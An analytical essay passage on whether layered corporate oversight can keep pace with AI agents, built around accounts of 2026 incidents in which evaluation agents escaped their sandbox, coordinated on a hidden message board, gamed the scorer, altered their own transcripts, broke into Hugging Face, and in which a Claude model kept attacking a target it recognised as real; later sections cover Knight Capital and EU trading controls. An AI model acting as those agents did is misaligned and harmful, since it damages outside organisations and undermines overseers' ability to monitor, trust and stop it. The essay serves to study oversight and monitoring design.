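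One reply is that managers have never had to keep making the decisions they delegate. Firms handed stock reordering to formulas more than half a century ago, and their directors did not lose control. Owners and boards also keep the legal right to take back any decision. Bohnsack and de Wet offer a version of this reply themselves, comparing the leaders of a highly automated firm to the passenger in a self-driving car, who still chooses the destination and can intervene in an emergency.

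The reply works as long as the company can actually use that right. A firm that disliked the results of its stock formula could change it the same afternoon. To take back the choice of suppliers, the company would need buyers who know the market, other suppliers willing to deliver and enough time to make the change. After a year without buyers it may have none of these, even though it still has the legal authority to choose. A board can check this by asking how many weeks the company would need before it could do the work without the agents, and whether that number has grown since it last asked.

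## The 2026 agent incidents: which level noticed, and when

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By then agents had been misusing one of OpenAI's internal services for two months, and OpenAI staff had seen signs of it on three occasions. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates these signs precisely enough to trace how far each one was passed on within the organisation.

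The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and use flaws in software. OpenAI ran it without the safeguards of its commercial products because it wanted to measure the models' maximum capability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they all installed software from the same internal store, a product called Artifactory. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the tasks remain unsolved by any model, and some are probably impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for another way to pass, and 93% of the tasks they discussed with one another were among those 198.

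A warning can fail at four points. It fails at observation if nobody looks at the evidence, at interpretation if somebody sees the evidence but misjudges it, at escalation if the people who see it don't pass it on, and at authority if they recognise the danger but lack the right or the means to stop it. The table applies these categories to OpenAI's account.

| Date (2026) | Signal | Who had it | What followed | Main failure |
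|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 12 May | Agents leave each other messages on Artifactory | Nobody, as far as is known | Nothing | Observation |
| About 26 May | Message board in use; forbidden internet access | An internal team | No recorded response | Probably escalation |
| 27 June | Alert about scanning inside the research network | On-call responders | The run continues | Interpretation, then escalation |
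| 5 July | Outage; signs of a break-in with administrator rights | Incident responders | Repairs; work resumes on 7 July | Interpretation |
| 8–13 July | New message board; attack on Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI, as far as is known | Hugging Face shuts the agents out | Observation |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face's public disclosure | OpenAI, as a customer | OpenAI asks whether its own data is affected | Interpretation |
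| 19 July | Alert about unusual account activity | Incident responders | They begin stopping runs after five and a half hours | Authority, in part |

### Three warnings before the intrusion

On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file that was missing from its environment, so it left a note on Artifactory asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. Around 26 May, when agents first used Artifactory to reach the internet, an internal team saw an agent using this message board and also saw some of the forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not report what the team concluded or whom it told. The table's entry, "probably escalation", is inferred from what leaders still did not know six weeks later. The team may instead have thought the behaviour harmless, in which case the failure was one of interpretation.

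On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and worked out that its agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to move through the network. On-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run. Agents had gained administrator rights over Artifactory on 26 June, but OpenAI mentions evidence of this only in its account of the 5 July investigation.

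The advice may have looked better at the time than it does now. ExploitGym agents are supposed to attack software, so a responder would expect activity that resembles an attack and would need a clear standard for when it had gone too far. OpenAI also does not publish how many other alerts its staff handled that month. If most were false alarms, letting the run continue was a more ordinary mistake than it seems in hindsight. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* concludes that the company "missed and failed to act on" several signs. "Failed to act on" describes 27 June better than "missed", since the responders had found the message board and decided it could wait.

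Late on 4 July the agents overloaded Artifactory until it stopped working. The investigation found an unauthorised user account and other changes that only an administrator could have made. Responders took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the routes they had found and told the vendor about the flaw. Most of the chain worked this time, but only after an outage. The repairs addressed a software flaw and did not change the agents' behaviour. OpenAI resumed its security evaluations on 7 July. An agent reached the internet again just after midnight (UTC), and by the following afternoon agents had set up a new message board by a different method. The research model behind most of this activity had been in training while the earlier board existed, so deleting the old messages could not remove whatever it had learned from them.

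The board's quick return suggests that stopping the single run on 27 June would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. A week later, OpenAI paused much more than one run, and the agents still found another route. To prevent the attack, someone would probably have had to recognise that agents in separate runs kept doing the same thing, and hold them all back until the reason was clear.

### What the leaders did not know

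On 5 and 6 July, while responders were repairing Artifactory, the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response", OpenAI writes. People at the operational level had already found the board twice: one team saw it in use in May, and on-call responders identified it in June. The leaders were about to approve repairs without this information. OpenAI does not name them or give their rank, but they were responsible for a process that covers many runs, which matches the management level.

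The three warnings came, in order, from a training run, a security evaluation and a broken service, and each looked like a local problem when it arrived. Someone who had all three would have seen that agents doing unrelated work were using the same service to communicate with one another and to get past the limits on their access. But the reports came from different teams, and OpenAI's account contains no sign that they reached the same person before the attack.

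Leaders told only that "agents are leaving notes in a software store" might not have seen why it mattered. They also had to know that some of the agents came from models still in training, and that training can reward a bad habit if it helps a model finish its tasks. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly level, so a manager who saw only the total would have noticed nothing unusual. But the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply.

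Security alerts normally go to responders who do not usually work with training data of this sort, rather than to the researchers who do. OpenAI acknowledges that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident and may need several specialist teams. The warning therefore had to pass between departments as well as up the hierarchy, and dividing an organisation into three levels does nothing to ensure that.

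No outside source has confirmed what the leaders knew. OpenAI wrote the sentence about itself after the Alabama attorney general had sent it a subpoena over the incident, Axios reports, so it had reason to choose its words about its leaders carefully. The admission is still awkward for the company, and OpenAI adds that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

The sentence also covers only one group of leaders on two days. The earliest involvement of senior executives that OpenAI describes came after it had established the scope of the activity, when teams reported to them regularly during the company-wide response. OpenAI mentions the board-level Safety and Security Committee only in connection with oversight of its safety practices and the remedies. It is unknown whether anyone had told the strategic level about the warnings of May, June or early July.

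The account doesn't describe anyone who wanted to stop the agents and was refused. But it says the on-call staff "advised" on 27 June, which doesn't make clear who had the authority to decide. OpenAI now intends to clarify who may pause or end agents' work in such cases, so this was probably unclear in June.

### The victim noticed first

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one compromised machine to administrator access in several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. OpenAI records no alert of its own about this activity. The evidence existed, but nobody had the job of reviewing it. OpenAI already had software that monitored models' written reasoning, but used it mainly on staff who programmed with agents, and much less on research and testing.

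Hugging Face noticed the break-in through a combination of security signals, which its monitoring software sorts using language models. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, the company attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system but did not yet know which model was behind it. It had used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events in hours, after commercial models refused the work because the material resembled an attack. Hugging Face does not state how long the intruders were inside before it noticed them. It has since improved its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the response over that weekend was slower.

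The attack ended in two stages. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an outside process probably killed them, but nobody has identified it. On 13 July, Hugging Face locked out the rest. Neither account credits OpenAI's overseers with stopping the attack.

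OpenAI learned of the disclosure within a day. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected, treating the disclosure as a possible problem with a supplier. Less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI had been repairing damage from agents that had broken into its own systems. The staff who handled the news may have believed that those repairs had cut the agents off from the internet, in which case they had little reason to suspect the agents.

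The alert that finally prompted a response came at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July and concerned a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own research systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool, so a single intrusion could have weakened several safeguards. Responders apparently had the authority to stop the runs that Sunday but lacked a fast way to do it everywhere. OpenAI is now developing tools to halt evaluations quickly by type of agent or task.

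Even then, OpenAI did not know that its agents had reached Hugging Face's servers. On 20 July its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them in its response to the intrusion. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. This was nine days after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI announced its responsibility the next day.

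OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on weekends, as did most of the attack. Three alerts are too few to establish a pattern, but agents work just as fast at weekends, when fewer of the people who could interpret an alert are likely to be at work.

### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited researchers from two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells.

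The activity would have been visible both in single runs and across runs. Agents often wrote in their reasoning that what they were doing was outside their task, so a reviewer who read the right transcript could have seen this directly. Across runs, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages within three hours of the message board's first message. The part of Artifactory that contained the board held about 20 million entries. From a first inspection of a random sample, Wijk and colleagues estimate that fewer than 5% of the entries outside the board came from ordinary use, and that most related to cheating on security tasks. If that is right, a manager who had drawn a few dozen of those entries at random would have found misuse in nearly all of them.

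Agents did not report one another to people. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none did so. Some raised their worries on the message board instead. In one exchange, an agent asked the others for permission to email the owner of a private dataset. Another agent refused on ethical grounds, and the first dropped the idea. The agents had developed a working system for escalating concerns to one another, but it did not include any person. In a human team of 1,200, someone might well have told a supervisor.

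The two reports differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's report says they were trying to find solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the expected answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers and fail them for cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so they could have passed without attacking anyone. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour detected an interest in the scorer in 97 and in solutions or other agents' records in 89. The motives overlap too much to separate sharply, but a monitor that looked only for copied answers could have missed much of the effort.

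These findings come from three people who spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, and they spoke to nine researchers in some depth. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth around $400,000. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove confidential details from the text, though Wijk and colleagues state that they mention any removal important to their conclusions. Nearly all their material dates from 7 July or later, so they can say little about the warnings of May and June. OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident were outside their remit, so the account of which level knew what still depends almost entirely on OpenAI.

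The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis, even though it was one of the two models that had taken part. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it tended to take the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They could not rule out that it had misled them. The counts of agents and messages are probably the most reliable part of the report, because they come from stored records that the investigators could trace to particular runs. The claims about motives depend more on the model's judgement.

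The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the access METR considers necessary for a thorough investigation, including the ability to run the models involved and search their training data. The investigators could not run the main model because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident, and the model's training was outside their scope.

### Whether overseers could trust the records

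Some agents tampered with the records of their own actions. The two reports give different impressions of whether this affected what an overseer would have seen. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool-use records affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained altered passages. All the alterations they found were small tests and easy to recognise, but they add that their search missed some cases and that more careful tampering would have been harder to detect.

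Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors use logs other than the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators, but neither report settles this. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check its claims. Until someone explains the difference, it is safer to assume that an agent's transcript can be wrong in places and to compare it with logs the agent cannot access.

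The alterations probably did not delay detection in July, because OpenAI's monitoring did not cover these runs. They were aimed at the automatic scorer, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people. The agents did not alter their written reasoning and discussed the tampering openly in it, so an overseer who read it would have learned about the tampering.

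### OpenAI's test of its automatic reviewer

After the incident, OpenAI tested whether a safeguard from its commercial products would have detected the attack. The safeguard was the auto-review mode of Codex, its programming agent, in which a second model checks actions that need extra permissions before they take effect. In experiments OpenAI calls preliminary, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. OpenAI also claims that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face.

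The second claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI does not report how many runs it tested, how many dangerous actions the reviewer missed or how often it flagged harmless ones. False alarms are especially hard to avoid in security tests, because the permitted actions also look like attacks. OpenAI notes that its product safeguards would have flagged the agents' ordinary work on ExploitGym as unsafe. If the same warning covers both the assigned task and the break-in, a responder cannot tell from it which one is happening.

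We can roughly estimate when a more selective monitor would have become convincing. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Suppose there were 20,000, all running at once, and the monitor flagged 90% of those on the message board and 1% of the others.

| Agents on the board | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 200 | 0.4% |
| 76 (six hours after the first message) | 68 | 199 | 26% |
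| 1,200 (whole period) | 1,080 | 188 | 85% |

The first agent would have been hard to pick out from the false alarms, but six hours later about one flag in four would have been correct, and the flagged runs would all have pointed to the same place. That was more than two days before agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers. The error rates are invented and agents started at different times, so the table only shows that OpenAI's claim of a day's warning is plausible.

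An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. On 27 June an alert worked and responders correctly identified the message board, but the run continued. A better monitor in July could have led to the same decision to continue, so OpenAI's new rule for pausing work after an alert may matter as much as the monitor.

### How long other breaches went unnoticed

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to check its own security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six, or about 1 in 23,500, in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. The six runs made up three incidents, the earliest in April. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding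 between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment.

This was a failure to notice clear evidence. In the four runs that affected one company, the model wrote in its reasoning that the target was real and continued anyway. Anthropic started its review on 23 July, stopped all its security evaluations that day and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The transcripts of the earliest cases had been available for about three months. Anthropic accepts that both it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Each may have relied on the other to do so.

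One outsider, a public software registry, did react at the time. Its automatic checks removed a harmful package about an hour after Claude had published it, by which time 15 systems had run it. But Anthropic does not mention receiving any warning as a result. The checks could detect a harmful package without any information that it came from a test of an AI model. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

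| Case | When it happened | Who noticed first | When the developer learned of it | When others were told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | Hugging Face on 20 July; public on 21 July |
| Anthropic's three breaches | From April | Anthropic, in a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | 23–24 July | Affected organisations from 27 July; public on 30 July |
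| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Not known | August | Government on 10 September |
| Test of Google's Gemini | May | Not known | Not known | Google confirmed it in September |

The dates for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and for Gemini are unconfirmed and unsourced, so the first two rows are more reliable. In both, something outside the developer prompted the discovery. OpenAI needed Hugging Face's reply to make the connection, and Anthropic started looking because of OpenAI.

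An average delay calculated from such a list would be misleading, because a breach appears in it only after somebody has noticed, so the slowest discoveries are missing. If an agent broke into a company in June 2026 and the company doesn't find out until 2027, the case is not on any list yet. Larger collections have the same gap. The Decoder reports that METR documented 44 incidents in May 2026 in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, but METR could count only incidents that had come to light.

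The cases also don't show how often agents in ordinary businesses do such things. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents were taking security tests that asked them to break into computers, and the developers had switched off safeguards to see what the models could do. In preliminary experiments by OpenAI, running a model with the instructions and software of a commercial product could reduce its tendency to attack systems outside the task more than a hundredfold. A purchasing agent has a different task and usually much less time to spend on it. How people handled the incidents is easier to compare with an ordinary company, because transcripts can go unread and warnings can stay within one team whatever the agents' task.

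## When fast actions have strategic effects: does layered oversight hold?

OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's systems within hours, and OpenAI needed nine days to connect them with the intrusion. Acting on the earlier warnings might have shortened that delay. But there is also a more general argument, that an organisation with several levels will be too slow for agents however well each level does its job. It has four steps:

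1. Higher levels of an organisation see and decide more slowly than lower ones.
2. This is safe only if the harms that need the higher levels' judgement also develop slowly.
3. Agents can cause strategic effects in operational time, which means seconds to hours.
4. The level that is competent to judge such an effect therefore learns of it too late.

The claim that higher levels are slower is hard to dispute as a description of routine work. Anthony recommended condensed and less frequent reports for them, and many boards meet once a quarter. An urgent call can reach a chief executive within minutes, but only after someone lower down has recognised the emergency. It is less obvious that harms used to develop at a speed that matched these levels, or that agents have changed this.

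### Why slow levels can usually govern fast ones

The economist Herbert Simon's 1962 essay "The Architecture of Complexity" gives the classic account of speed in hierarchies. Simon described a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within a room reach the same temperature in hours, while the rooms take days.

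Suppose, using invented numbers, that a temperature difference shrinks to e^(−*t*/*τ*) of its original size after time *t*, where *τ* is one hour inside a room and 48 hours between rooms. After five hours, less than 1% of the differences inside a room remain, but 90% of the differences between rooms do. One average reading per room is therefore enough to predict how the building will change over the coming week, without measuring each cubicle.

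Simon called systems of this kind nearly decomposable. Their parts behave almost independently in the short run and affect each other only through aggregates in the long run. He thought many natural and social systems, including organisations, have roughly this form, but did not claim that all do.

Slow oversight at the top is safe if a company's departments are separate enough that the effects of individual orders stay inside the purchasing department, and the rest of the company notices only slow-moving totals such as stock and spending. A board that sees those totals once a quarter then misses little that it needs. This conclusion about oversight is an inference from Simon's account, and it depends on that separation. If one order can affect the whole company within seconds, the quarterly totals come too late.

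Control engineers meet a related problem when the part of a system that should change slowly starts to change quickly. In *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, Eslami and Yu (2026) define agency as the authority to change, during operation, things that a designer would normally fix. At the lowest of their five levels, the agent follows a fixed policy. At successively higher levels, it can adapt its settings, choose between strategies, rearrange its workflow and revise its own goals. Engineers already have proofs that several of these changes are safe one at a time if they happen slowly enough. Eslami and Yu argue that the difficulty comes from combining them, because two mechanisms that are each stable alone may become unstable together, especially if information arrives late.

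Their mathematics describes physical systems such as vehicles and robots, for which engineers can write down equations of motion. Nobody has such equations for a company, so the result suggests a risk for companies but does not prove one. It does explain why an agent that can reinterpret its own task is harder to supervise from above than a fast machine with a fixed task. The agent's goal can change quickly, and without executives changing it.

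### How agents reach strategic effects in operational time

A company's internal controls depended partly on people working slowly. A buyer took a week to negotiate a contract, a lawyer took two days to read it, and an accountant released payments on Fridays. These delays were a nuisance, but they gave others time to object.

Agents can remove several of them at once. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes finance agents that extract the data from an invoice, check it against the purchase order, route it for approval and trigger the payment through a bank's interface. The paper classifies what such agents do and gives no figures on how often one pays without a person's approval.

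An organisation's legal position can change just as quickly. Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent's legal treatment depends on where it operates, what it does to outside systems and whose rights it affects, and hardly at all on how its developer built it. If a company extends its invoice agent to judging customers' creditworthiness, the agent can enter the high-risk category of the EU's AI Act. A manager could make that change in an afternoon by rewriting the agent's instructions. The high-risk obligations would apply later, because the EU has postponed them to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

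These examples show that strategic effects can happen quickly, but not how often they do, and no count seems to exist.

### The response-time condition

Whether a level can prevent an effect depends on two durations. Response time runs from the harmful action to an effective intervention, so the condition is:

detection + escalation + decision + execution < time until the effect cannot be undone

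Suppose the company with 200 purchasing agents needs 30 minutes to notice a fault, 90 minutes to reach an executive, 90 minutes to decide and 30 minutes to halt the agents. After those four hours, the company could still cancel an order if the supplier allows cancellation until the next morning, but it would be far too late to stop a contract that binds the company on signature.

Many effects build up, so the company also has to ask how much harm accumulates during the response. The purchasing agents can commit 50 million euros in an eight-hour day, or 6.25 million an hour, although every order obeys its cap of 5,000 euros. A four-hour response allows them to commit 25 million. If the board will tolerate only 10 million, the company has to respond faster or slow the agents down:

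highest safe rate = tolerated loss / response time

With a four-hour response time, the limit for the whole fleet is 2.5 million euros an hour. The table shows how strongly this limit depends on the response time.

| Response time | Committed at 6.25 million euros an hour | Highest rate that keeps the total to 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | About 8,700 euros | 7.2 billion euros an hour |
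| 96 minutes | 10 million | 6.25 million an hour |
| 4 hours | 25 million | 2.5 million an hour |
| 1 working day | 50 million | 1.25 million an hour |
| 1 quarter (65 working days) | 3.25 billion | About 19,000 euros an hour |

The fleet normally spends about 500,000 euros an hour, so a limit of 2.5 million is five times normal and would seldom get in the way. If nobody responded until the next quarterly board meeting, a limit low enough to keep the company safe would stop about 96% of ordinary purchasing, and no company could work like that. The board can therefore choose how much loss to tolerate, but another part of the organisation has to respond.

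The company should also apply the hourly limit to the previous 60 minutes at every moment. If the limit instead resets at the top of each hour, agents can spend 2.5 million euros just before ten o'clock and another 2.5 million just after. A four-hour response can then overlap five clock hours and allow 12.5 million. The company should base the limit on the slowest response it expects. If the agents also work at weekends and nobody checks on them between six on Friday evening and eight on Monday morning, the safe rate falls to about 160,000 euros an hour.

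Being able to undo an action has the same effect as responding faster, because 25 million euros of orders is a commitment and not yet a loss. If the company could recover 60% of the money by cancelling orders and reselling goods, it would lose 10 million, and a four-hour response would be good enough without any new limit.

The calculation works only for harm that can be quantified and added up. It doesn't work for a single action that does immediate, irreversible harm, such as sending customers' records to a stranger. Intervening after that action is too late, however fast the response, so only a check before the action is useful.

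### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Share trading is the best available test of the argument because its machines have acted faster than their supervisors for decades. The most instructive failure occurred at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of all trading in American listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the firm's settlement with the American securities regulator (the SEC), describes what happened in enough detail to time the failures. Knight neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

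Knight's routing software took customers' orders, split them into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. For a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange, Knight replaced an old function called Power Peg, unused since 2003, and reused the switch that had once activated it. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked his work. When the programme began on 1 August 2012, the switch started Power Peg on that server. Power Peg was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted the shares without retesting the function, so it kept trading.

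Within about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. It bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It eventually lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million per minute of the fault.

The Knight case confirms that fast software can have a strategic effect on an operational timescale. The SEC reports that Knight had significant capital problems afterwards, and by July 2013 it had combined with another firm. But the timing does not fit the claim that people at the competent level found out too late.

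The first evidence came at about 8:01 that morning, when one of Knight's systems began sending e-mails to a group of staff. The 97 e-mails mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 9:30, so the operational level had almost an hour and a half to act before any harm occurred. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them.

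Senior people also noticed at the opening that a large volume of shares was building up in an internal account. Their monitoring screen raised no alarms, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account collected trades from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where the shares came from. Knight had given the account a limit of $2 million, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. At their average growth rate of about $2.5 million a second, the unwanted positions would have passed that limit within the first second.

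Technicians made the fault worse when they tried to repair it. While the router was still trading, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for staff to follow in such an incident, and that staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

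Knight's strategic level had much longer to prevent this. Since 2011, American rules had required brokers to have firm-wide financial limits that block orders automatically. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk accidentally used test data in the live market. It fixed that fault but did not ask more broadly whether its systems could send wrong orders. Its compliance reviews mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, which could not reveal a missing one. In March 2012, the chief executive signed the required annual certificate without noticing that it certified only that Knight had "processes" for complying, not that its controls complied.

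Knight is therefore weak evidence that strategic oversight is too slow for fast machines. The firm's leaders could not have worked out the right response in 45 minutes, but they didn't need to, because the time to decide how much the firm could afford to lose was the year before. Knight agreed to pay $12 million, a small sum compared with its loss, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the 2011 requirements.

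### How European rules divide the work between fast and slow levels

The controls that the European Union requires of firms that trade by algorithm closely match the ones Knight lacked. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) assigns each task to people or software that can perform it in the time available.

| When | What the firm must do | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Before an algorithm goes live | Set limits on prices, on the value and number of orders, on positions and on the number of markets | The firm; a person named by senior management authorises the launch |
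| Before each order | Block prices and sizes outside the limits, and orders that endanger the firm's own risk thresholds | Software |
| During trading | Disable a strategy after a set number of repetitions; raise alerts within five seconds | Software, then the trader and an independent risk function |
| In an emergency | Cancel any or all orders that have not yet gone through | Staff with access to the "kill functionality" |
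| Every year | Assess the systems and controls, and test them at twice the highest volume of the past six months | Risk management and internal audit; senior management approves the report |

Senior managers answer for this scheme, but it doesn't require them to decide anything within seconds. The firm bases its risk limits on its capital and its tolerance for risk, and software applies those limits at the speed of trading. If a strategy switches off automatically, it stays off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Because the higher levels are slow, the regulation in effect has them make their judgements at times when slowness does no harm.

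The five-second rule covers only detection. After the alert, the firm must act "as soon as possible", and it must regularly test whether staff with enough authority can reach each other outside trading hours. At Knight's average rate, unwanted positions would have grown by about $12 million in the five seconds before an alert. If staff had then needed five minutes to respond, the positions would have grown by about $740 million more, so the automatic limits would have mattered more than the alert.

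A kill function is also limited because it cancels waiting orders but cannot reverse completed trades. If Knight had used one after ten minutes, it would still have owned or owed more than a billion dollars of shares, assuming the positions built up evenly. A firm must therefore plan how to manage the remaining positions after a shutdown, and how to shut down without disturbing the market.

### What trading firms' record says about limits and halts

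The European rules took effect in January 2018 but have not prevented every accident. On 2 May 2022, share prices across the Nordic countries suddenly fell after a trader at Citigroup in London, where the same rules applied, made a typing error. According to the British regulators who fined the bank in 2024, the trader meant to sell shares worth $58 million but created an order for $444 billion. The trader was able to dismiss a warning without reading all of it. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of the order, and the rest went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order.

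The automatic blocks thus stopped over half of the order, while the warning that relied on a person's attention stopped none of it. The outcome could have been much worse, but a limit that lets through $189 billion by mistake is too high. Deloitte's *Mind the Gaps* reports that the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, and its national counterparts responded by reviewing firms' controls in 2024. ESMA (2026) then published guidance for supervisors on areas where their practices had diverged, including pre-trade controls, governance and testing. Firms and supervisors can evidently apply even detailed rules quite differently.

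Evidence on halting a whole market is mixed. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, an automatic mechanism paused trading in a major American stock-index future for five seconds. The two responsible regulators reported that the price stabilised when trading resumed and then began to recover. The pause did not cover individual shares, many of which kept falling for several minutes. A single episode also cannot show that the recovery depended on the pause.

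China had a worse experience in January 2016. Its new circuit breaker stopped trading for 15 minutes if a main index moved by 5% and for the rest of the day if it moved by 7%. It closed the market early on two of its first four days, and the regulator suspended it. A common explanation is that investors hurried to sell before the next halt locked them in. Agents could behave similarly. If a purchasing agent can see that the fleet is close to its limit, it may place tomorrow's orders now.

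### Where agents differ from trading algorithms

Every shareholding has a price and a quantity, so a computer can add up a firm's exposure many times a second and compare it with a limit. Many agent actions can't be measured this way.

| Action by an agent | What a limit could count | When it becomes hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering standard parts | Euros | When the supplier ships them |
| Signing a two-year contract | Euros and months, but not an unusual clause | On signature |
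| Deleting records | Number of records, but not their importance | When the last backup expires |
| E-mailing a confidential plan | Number of e-mails, but not their content | Within seconds |
| Making a public promise to customers | Hardly anything useful | Within seconds |

A limit of 100 e-mails an hour would contain an agent that had started to send spam, but not stop a single message that gives a competitor the company's plans. Software can read messages and judge their content, though like any check that relies on judgement, it will miss some cases and raise false alarms.

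Trading algorithms also have fewer ways around a limit than AI agents do. Knight's router could do little except send orders to exchanges, so a control on its outgoing orders would have caught any fault inside it. An agent with a shell and a browser may find another route, as OpenAI's did after the repairs of early July. A company can reliably apply a spending limit in its purchasing system if every order has to pass through it, but the limit covers less if agents can also use a company credit card on a website.

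The exchange adds a layer of oversight that most AI agents lack. Under the FCA's *Article 12 General monitoring obligations*, the British version of a European rule, trading venues must limit the flow of orders, monitor each member's orders individually and in total, and raise alerts within five seconds. The exchange's controls may therefore catch a fault that the broker's miss. No comparable institution monitors what agents send to suppliers, customers and websites. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that regulators with only intermittent oversight lack the tools to intervene in agents' actions, so the state is the slow outer level here.

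The comparison with trading is too pessimistic in one respect, because few companies let agents commit money at anything like Knight's rate. If a purchasing agent has to wait for suppliers to reply, and its orders can be cancelled until the goods leave the warehouse, its overseers have hours or days to intervene. The methods that contain trading algorithms should be more than fast enough for such work.

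### Strategic judgement exercised in advance

The claim that the level competent to judge an effect learns of it too late assumes that executives judge each effect after it has begun. The trading rules instead have firms judge effects beforehand, and Baum and colleagues propose a more general version of this for agents. Besides setting rules and escalation conditions, the person responsible would state the agent's purposes and the considerations it should weigh when no rule applies.

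The paper's example is an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. It declines many meetings, each for a good reason, but over a week the refusals fall mostly on students who want supervision. No single refusal reveals the problem. The leader may never have written down that supervising students matters to her, but she can realise that it does by reviewing the week's refusals, and then add this to the agent's instructions.

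Baum and colleagues expect such reviews to run at several speeds, some during a task, some at the end of a working period and others when the leader's role or the organisation changes. The slow reviews draw on material from the quick ones and set the terms for them. This resembles Simon's hierarchy, except that people have to build and maintain the separation between fast and slow.

Some rules made in advance can stop failures that nobody foresaw, because they apply whatever the cause. Nobody at Knight imagined that a forgotten function would start running on one of its eight servers, but a firm-wide limit on losses would still have stopped it. After an earlier loss, Knight had instead added a check on test data, which could prevent only the fault behind that loss.

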